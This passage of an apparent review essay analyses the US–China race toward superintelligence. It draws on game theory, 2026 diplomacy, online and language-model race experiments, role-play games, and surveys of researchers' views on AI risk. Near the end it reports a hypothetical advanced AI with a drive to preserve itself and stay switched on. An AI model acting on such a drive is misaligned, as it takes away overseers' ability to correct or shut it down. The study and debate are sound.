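The realist argument works even if every government judges its situation correctly, but Jervis also studied how governments misjudge it. In a 1976 book, he described leaders who think their own peaceful intentions are obvious. When a rival responds to their weapons with weapons of its own, these leaders conclude that it must be aggressive, since they think it had nothing to fear from them. This is a form of overprecision, because they are too certain of what the other side knows.

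A second error is mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to win. This example adapts Fearon's 1995 bargaining argument about war. Suppose leadership in AI is worth 100, and each of two countries would lose 10 in money and risk by racing. If both think the race is even, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from racing. An agreement to share the benefits equally would give each 50, so both prefer it. Now suppose each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 60 from racing and will not accept less from an agreement. No agreement can satisfy both, because together they want 120 and there is only 100 to share.

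Neither side has to underestimate the danger for this to happen. Both know that racing will cost them 10.

Fearon thought mutual optimism could arise without a psychological bias. Each government has secrets about its own strength and reason to exaggerate that strength to get better terms, so its rival may sensibly disbelieve it. Dominic Johnson, who co-wrote the evolutionary model of overconfidence, argued in a 2004 book that people's tendency to overrate themselves also leads states into war. Inspections could correct a disagreement caused by secrecy, but an overconfident leader may find reasons to dismiss what the inspectors report.

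*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise and often wrong. Sarah Kreps argues, in her volume with colleagues, that the greatest danger is a long period of this uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals being open with one another while they race, which competition discourages.

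Fearon identified another obstacle to a deal, which can arise without overconfidence. A state that expects to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to leave its rival alone afterwards. Two governments could agree exactly on which was ahead and still fail to reach a deal, because the weaker one would have no way to enforce it later.

### Which game fits?

In the RAND model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from a disaster is small compared with the advantage of arriving first, and an assurance game if the harm is large. Despite their paper's title, Abraham and colleagues leave open which game describes the United States and China. They say it depends on how the two governments see the risks and rewards, and they assume that both see them the same way.

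They also present a version with many rounds. In each round, the countries choose their pace again, and AGI may or may not arrive. Until it arrives, both countries gain something from lesser advances. If one country breaks mutual restraint, it gets a head start of one round, and then both race in every later round.

This example uses the payoffs that gave a prisoner's dilemma in the single-round game: 10 for being first, 2 for being second and a loss of 1 from disaster. It also assumes that lesser advances earn each country 1 per round when both go at the same pace, and earn 1.2 for a country that accelerates alone. Their formulas give the following values.

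| Chance that AGI arrives in a given round | Value of keeping to restraint | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.1 |

The threat of a long race makes restraint worthwhile when AGI is probably many rounds away, but it is too weak when there is an even chance that AGI will arrive before the rival can respond. Two governments that expect AGI soon may therefore find restraint harder to sustain than two that expect it in decades, even if they agree about its dangers. The result also depends on each country noticing within one round that the other has cheated.

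In 2026, an online essayist argued more bluntly that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because even a small chance of catastrophe can make it an assurance game. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough. This threshold depends on whether a country would build if its rival held back. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect it, because a rival that holds back cannot win.

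That last point is correct, but it applies only when the rival is certain to hold back. Under the essayist's assumptions, suppose victory is worth 1 and catastrophe −9, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and the two sides are equally likely to win if both build. If losing is worth −1, a country should hold back when it thinks there is more than a 44 percent chance that its rival will too. If losing is worth −3, that threshold rises to 62 percent. Fear of losing cannot turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it raises the amount of trust that restraint requires. Realists expect distrust, so they can accept that the race is an assurance game and still predict that both sides will race.

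### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race to superintelligence in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and compared a lead of a year or more to the technological superiority of the American-led forces that defeated Iraq in 1991. He thought China could still compete because it can build power plants and data centres quickly and steal the results of American research. He believed the survival of the free world was at stake, because an authoritarian government that won might use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

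Aschenbrenner took the risk of losing control of AI seriously and used it as a reason to race. He argued that a country far ahead of its rivals can "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra months on safety at the most dangerous stage. A country two months ahead cannot spend six months on safety without falling behind. This agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which doubling the lead doubles the level of safety the leader can adopt, up to complete safety. He also expected a strong lead to help Washington persuade other countries to accept an international safety regime.

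Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but present further arguments for it. Researchers may need very capable systems in order to learn how to control them, and such systems may do some of that research themselves. If so, slower development would also slow safety research. Delay also postpones any benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases.

The argument is strongest if China will race regardless. American restraint would then leave Americans exposed to a Chinese accident or, if there were no accident, to Chinese dominance. To accept this argument, someone must believe that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, that China would not hold back, and that the United States would actually use its lead to improve safety. They need not believe that racing is safe or that American developers are especially careful.

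### The case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the loser. The winner might need a very large lead, which would be hard to keep. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, which is too low to stop a powerful state from stealing a model. A government that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

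Critics also argue that racing undermines the safety work its supporters rely on. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Much of their work is measuring how dangerous a system is, which is of little use if nobody can stop development when the results are bad. Other protections, such as laws and treaties, take more time than faster AI research allows.

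*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether the US government would use a lead to improve safety. It says the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but shows little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. It also warns that an American monopoly could give power to a dictator at home. Finally, it says Aschenbrenner did not explain how the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first.

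Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out their argument in three payoff tables, which the next table combines. They ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers.

| Payoff to one country | Races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

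In the last row, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, so they conclude that racing is no longer always the best choice. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. So if a country's choice had no effect on its rival's, even a slight chance that the rival would race would make racing the better choice.

So their case depends on their further claim that a country can influence its rival by holding back. Suppose China has a 10 percent chance of holding back if the United States races. With the payoffs in the last row, racing is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Holding back is worth more only if it raises the chance of Chinese restraint above 40 percent. Nobody knows how much American restraint would raise that chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain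 to race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. They also favor inspections and penalties to make restraint by both sides more likely.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should deter one another instead of racing. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every government believed the threat, none would try to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum connect the proposal to defensive realism because it assumes that states care most about their own survival. The main objection is that this policy could start a war. If developers learned to block sabotage and cyberattacks, only bombing would remain, and a government that misjudged what was happening in a data centre might bomb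 a country that has nuclear weapons.

### Can talk of a race create one?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. They warned that such talk could encourage developers to skip precautions, make it harder for countries to cooperate, and start the race it describes. A government that keeps hearing that its rival is determined to win has reason to expect little restraint from that rival, and therefore to speed up its own development.

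Some people also benefit from talk of rivalry between states. OpenAI has argued that certain rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that people linked to the United States are almost entirely responsible for the story that China is racing to superintelligence. The paper compares the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

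A realist could reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The two countries are also in dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A realist would add that a sensible government watches what its rival builds and gives little weight to the rival's speeches.

Whether realists or their critics are right depends partly on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk that changes what a country expects from its rival should not change its choice, but in an assurance game, the same talk could push two hesitant governments into a race. The realist reply shows that the United States and China would be rivals however they described their relationship, but rivals need not race to build superintelligence.

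The critics say both that talk of a race can start one and that China is not visibly racing. These claims are in tension, because Americans have talked of a race for years. If China is still not racing, talk alone probably has little effect, though it might have more if American spending and policy matched it.

### The diplomacy of 2026

The American government used these arguments in 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, after leading AI researchers had called for restraint, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

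Bessent's first remark reflects the reasoning of a player in an assurance game who does not trust the other side. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would do better to race even if China paused, so he would not have needed to mention what China would do. His second remark is closer to offensive realism, because in it he puts relative power above everything else. Both remarks are limited evidence of what he thinks, since politicians choose their words for an audience.

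President Donald Trump gave a different reason later that month, just after a three-day summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He said he would rather not combine American and Chinese work on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He also promised never to "stifle" the technology and again said that America was "leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

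If China agreed to pause and the United States could check that it had, Bessent's reason would disappear, but Trump's would remain because he wants to protect a lead. Aschenbrenner expected a country that was far ahead to use some of its advantage to take more care. Trump's position counts against this, because he believed that America was far ahead and gave the lead as a reason not to slow down.

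However, Trump's behaviour does not show that rivalry was the cause. He compared fears that AI will kill everyone to "hoaxes", and a leader who thinks there is almost no danger has little reason to slow down, even without competition from China.

At the September summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they would use it to alert each other to serious incidents, and that they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The talks involved no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

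Trump and Xi met again on 18 and 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

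Both defensive and offensive realists could have predicted this pattern, so it does not show which school is right. The two countries cooperated where neither would lose much relative power, but they did not limit the speed of development. Defensive realists can point to the alert channel as evidence that rivals will work together against shared dangers, and offensive realists can point to the lack of any limit on speed.

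American chip policy fits neither school well. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and has let the chipmaker Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that cared above all about staying ahead would be unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware that AI developers need most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. Domestic politics and commercial interests, which the simplest realist theories leave out, probably explain part of the policy.

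Xi's calls for cooperation are also hard to interpret. A Chinese government sincerely worried about AI would make them, but so would one that was behind and wanted the leader to slow down. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be better evidence, because China would be less likely to make it if it planned to cheat. The United States could have tested Bessent's claim that China would not pause by offering to pause if China did the same and accepted inspections. Trump's refusal to work with Xi on governing AI made such an offer unlikely, so the claim remains a guess.

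## Experiments and role-play exercises on racing

Researchers build small artificial races and watch how participants respond when a rival speeds up or pulls ahead, since nobody can rerun the contest between the United States and China with one of them removed. The participants have included people recruited online, language models, and professionals playing the parts of governments and companies. An older experiment with students bears on overconfidence, because it tested whether people overrate themselves when they decide to compete.

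### An online race between two companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in research, and paired them at random. Each person played a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

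In each round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Players also earned a small amount each round, in units worth two pence each.

| Player's earnings in a round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or £2, and players who tied split the prize.

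A winner who had made Unsafe moves risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Players who lost the race never faced a setback, however many Unsafe moves they had made.

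The design comes from the round-by-round race games of Han and colleagues. The incentives depend heavily on the maximum risk. Two players who always played Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always played Unsafe could expect 61 each when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. Racing was therefore slightly better for both players in the 10 percent group, so an Unsafe move there did not indicate carelessness.

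In the other groups, both players would have done better to stay Safe, but a player could still gain by cheating a little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays Safe. A player that makes a single Unsafe move wins by half a step and takes the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

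### Both main predictions failed

Before collecting any data, the researchers publicly registered their predictions so that they could not change them to fit the results. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk to predict how often that person played Unsafe. To measure this appetite, they had each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

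Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people played Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. Their choice of gamble did not significantly predict their moves in the race.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that participants were not behaving as expected. That group played Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and risk appetite. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

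Participants took no more care when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 percent, although this cut the chance that a winner who always played Unsafe would keep the money from 40 to 10 percent. They had passed a test of the rules and saw their accumulated risk on screen every round, so they probably understood the danger. They may still have been too hopeful about winning, or about escaping a setback if they won. The experiment did not collect numerical estimates of either chance, so its results do not show whether participants were overconfident. Some may not have cared much because only £2 was at stake.

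### Copying a rival's risky move

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the moves. Exploratory analysis like this is useful for finding ideas to test, but when researchers look for enough patterns, some will seem convincing by chance.

People tended to play Unsafe after their rival had, which was the clearest pattern in the results. In the two fullest versions of the main analysis, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 84 and 90 percent when the player's own last move had been Safe. An 84 percent rise in the odds would take a player from a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to a 65 percent chance.

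The effect was weaker in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which accounts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play. A rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe response by only about 33 percent, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs in which both people were already inclined to play Unsafe, or had settled into it together. A cleaner test would use only people's responses to their rival's first move, because random matching makes that move independent of their own habits.

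Still, the pattern fits behavior in other games. People who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly often copy the other player's last move, so they would probably do the same at least sometimes in a race.

### How much does falling behind matter?

The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe development is weaker than the evidence for copying, although the paper's title gives the impression that falling behind is the main cause. In an analysis that adjusts for each player's first move, being a full step behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by 34 percent, with a p-value of 0.048. Without that adjustment, the p-value is 0.113. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

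Both results apply only when both players had just played Safe. When a player had just played Unsafe and the rival had played Safe, the estimate reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that ignores these combinations, being ahead also went with slightly more Unsafe play, but that result was not significant either.

The game's design causes some of this confusion. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who favor them tend to get ahead, which can hide any tendency for laggards to take risks. But the rules also gave laggards a good reason to play Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could take the higher payment every round without risk, which a laggard in AI development can't do.

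Earlier research on contests makes it more plausible that competition can reduce caution. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took a larger share of the rewards. In the same literature, the effect varies with the rules, people's past results and their standing in the contest.

A bigger problem for the claim that rivalry reduces caution is that everyone in the online race had a rival. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition. Measuring the effect of competition would require a group that chose between the same fast, risky method and slow, safe one with nobody to beat. Without that group, we cannot say whether the 56 percent rate of Unsafe play is higher than it would have been without a rival.

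### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Each model played against copies of itself.

The models differed widely in how often they played Unsafe over the first five rounds. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People averaged 56 percent.

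The next table shows how five of the models and the human players responded to the maximum risk. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Share of moves that were Unsafe | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
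| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models took more risks than people did, but they also cut back much more as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, cut back even more, playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. This roughly fits the payoffs, since at 10 percent two players who always play Unsafe do slightly better than two who always play Safe, while at 90 percent they do far worse.

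GPT-5.4-nano's averages resemble those of human players, so Pham and colleagues also compared whole sequences of moves, using a program to group similar ones. They found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared in the human games. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of these patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games matched none of the eleven.

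Models and people also seemed to react to different things. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the two players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly resembled people in this respect.

People's appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played, but a short description of an executive's attitude to risk could greatly change how a model played. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This shows that the models follow instructions about what kind of executive to be, not that they have stable attitudes to risk of their own.

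The team also ran races with three, four and five players. In most of the theoretical models, more competitors mean less caution. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payments per round and lengthened the instructions, so these races are a poor test of the theory.

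It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The team tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers gave it the results of each possible move in advance, its Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent, even though the game was the same. More capable models may understand the game better, but their moves alone would not prove that they do.

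Neither people nor models matched the theory well. Pham and colleagues reconstructed Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of this game, which assumes that players copy strategies that earn more. With its standard settings, the model predicts that Unsafe play will fall from 98 percent to 2 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. To fit the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that earnings barely affect which strategies players copy. With their best-fitting settings, a player comparing itself with someone who earns 10 units more has a 52.5 percent chance of copying them, compared with 50 percent if earnings had no effect. The model can therefore fit the human results without explaining much about them.

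*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, found similar differences between models. One of the GPT models tended towards an optimism that reminded the researchers of human wishful thinking. They hope that models can eventually play thousands of crises to explore questions that would be too expensive to study with people. Researchers would first need to know where the models reason as people do, and the AI race results suggest that this will vary by model.

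### Entering a market that rewards skill

None of these races measured whether players were overconfident. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, designed a game to do that. In each round, a group of students separately decided whether to enter a market with room for only two, four, six or eight successful businesses. The successful entrants shared $50, with more going to those who ranked higher. Every other entrant lost $10, and anyone who stayed out neither gained nor lost.

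If the market had room for four and nine people entered, the four successful entrants gained a total of $50 and the other five lost a total of $50. With any more entrants, the group as a whole lost money.

The ranking depended on chance in some rounds and, in others, on how well the entrants did on puzzles or a quiz, which they took only after making all their decisions. The game was otherwise the same, so if people entered more often when skill mattered, it was probably because they expected to beat the others.

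They did enter more often. The difference was larger in sessions where the researchers had told people in advance that skill would affect their earnings and let them decide whether to sign up. People who thought they were good at quizzes were presumably more likely to come, but they seem to have forgotten that the others had come for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake "reference group neglect". A quiz player who would beat most students can still be below average among people who volunteered for a quiz.

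This is a form of overplacement, and it could plausibly affect the founders of AI companies. A talented researcher who starts a laboratory may be right that she is better than most engineers at building safe systems, but her competitors are other talented researchers who thought the same about themselves. If founders overlook this, too many of them will enter the race.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, people may enjoy betting on something they know about more than betting on pure chance, so they would enter more often when skill mattered without being overconfident. Second, the result may depend on how hard the market looks. The chapter *Overconfidence* describes a later experiment by Moore and colleagues (2007), in which too many people entered when the industry looked easy to compete in but too few when it looked difficult. This matches the quiz pattern that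 Moore and Healy described.

Founders who saw building frontier AI as difficult might therefore be too reluctant to enter. But a founder with plenty of funding and a strong team might see the commercial contest as easier than the technical problem. Nobody has measured how difficult the contest looked to the founders of today's leading companies.

The losses in this experiment also fell only on the students who chose to enter, who each lost $10 of their own money if they misjudged their skill. The experiment can therefore help explain why too many firms might join a race, but it does not show how carefully they would behave once in it.

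### Role-playing the race

Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments, but they let players negotiate, spy on one another and break promises. The best documented one on AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

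In a typical game, 8 to 12 people form four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

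Most groups came from universities, training courses, think tanks and charities, but four games were for groups from AI companies. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

#### What kept happening

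The company teams usually raced each other. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, while putting most of their own research into making AI more capable. As they neared the most advanced systems, they rushed to do the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it.

In almost every game, the facilitator asked a team that was about to deploy such a system whether it wanted to wait. No team in any of the 43 games chose to delay because of an immediate safety concern, even though many of the players already knew about the dangers and some worked on them professionally.

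Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one team usually broke them. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader with cyberattacks or military force to stop it from finishing. Often more than one team reached the most advanced technology on the last turn, and one unsafe system was enough for the story to end badly.

Some players also showed restraint. In nearly every game, at least one team championed safety. Some players paused development before reaching the most advanced systems, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that this often led to a better ending. But players were not willing to stop once they had those systems. Players representing China were generally at least as careful as those representing the United States, and both governments were usually more careful than the companies.

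#### Were the players or the rules responsible?

The game's rules may explain part of that last result. Teams won by meeting certain goals, and the game ended at a fixed point, so a team that held back a finished system on the last turn could never release it. A real company that delays a release for six months may lose its lead, but it can still release the system afterwards.

The designers also built some of the other patterns into the game. They set it up so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and unsurprisingly, governments usually reacted to events. They deliberately made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to convince players that such speed was possible. When teams signed a treaty, some facilitators privately asked each one whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which would have suggested cheating to players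 who had not thought of it.

Another limitation is that the same three people helped design the games, ran them, decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions, and wrote the study. They had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They had also compared experiences over the years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

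The players, mostly American and European, also had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The apparent caution of the teams playing China may therefore reflect what Western players believe, or would like to believe, about China more than how its government would behave.

Still, the rules of the game probably don't fully explain why players refused to delay. Players with a professional interest in safety had good reason to be cautious, and the facilitator offered them the chance to delay, but they deployed anyway once they had a company to run and rivals to beat. Overconfidence about the dice rolls may have contributed, but nobody recorded what odds the players expected. Running the game with only one company, or with several extra turns after the first chance to deploy, would show how much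 competition and the approaching end of the game each contributed to the decision.

### From participants to company executives

Executives of AI companies might be more or less cautious than the participants in these studies. They have far more to lose than £2, and their lawyers, safety staff and directors can object to a risky decision, which could make them more cautious. But they may also have raised billions of dollars on a promise to be first, and unlike the participants, they can't walk away after 20 minutes, which could make them less cautious.

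Executives have also been selected much more heavily than most participants. In this respect, they resemble the students who signed up for the market game because they thought they were skilled, the group that showed the strongest signs of overplacement. Executives get far more feedback on their abilities than the students did, which might correct the mistake, but it is mostly about products and profits. A company that is good at both could still misjudge its safeguards.

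The experiments leave out harm to outsiders, the feature of AI development that worries people most. In the online race, a setback cost only the winner money. A serious AI accident would also hurt others, which might make some executives more careful and others less. A version of the game in which a setback also took money from bystanders would be easy to run, and we would learn more about AI from it than from another change in the winner's own risk.

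The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to executives than its size. It is quite plausible that executives, like online participants, respond to a rival's risky move with one of their own, because people do this in many different games. But there is no reason to think that a rival's risky move would raise executives' odds of making one by 84 percent. Executives would also often respond late or to the wrong thing, because companies can hide their work for months, whereas players in the experiment saw every move their rival made.

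Unlike the online participants, executives can also talk to their rivals before deciding. Players in Intelligence Rising could too. Few of them reached an agreement to slow down, but they had only an afternoon to build trust.

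## What developers believe about risk and how well calibrated they are

The experiments recorded what players did but not the odds they expected, so they cannot show whether overconfidence drove the players' choices. The evidence about AI developers' beliefs is more direct. Many developers have said publicly how dangerous they think their work is, and researchers have surveyed thousands of others in the field. Most survey respondents are academics, while most of the public estimates come from a few people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

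### What AI researchers tell surveys

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys. Its *FAQ* lists four, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. As of October 2025, the group had not published the results of the 2024 survey.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues included a question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. About two thirds of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

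These numbers are rough because the answers depend heavily on the wording. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the typical respondent in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, but at 10 percent when the question specified losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Answers about timing were even less consistent. In 2023, respondents expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116.

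University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent saw more risks. The survey also asked what worried them most about AI, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) reports that most answers were not about human extinction. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about disinformation.

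Survey results depend on who answers as well as on what is asked. When researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts extinction question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

### Why the experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about 18 worked in industry, a category that includes both frontier developers and every other company that uses AI.

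The table gives average agreement with four statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
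| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry respondents were the most likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. There were so few of them that their differences from academics could easily be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else was much larger.

Field found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a tool that we can control and switch off, and they tend to want AGI soon. People in the other expect advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself, and they want to wait. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build AGI.

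Many respondents knew little about safety research. For example, 63 percent had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew less were less worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

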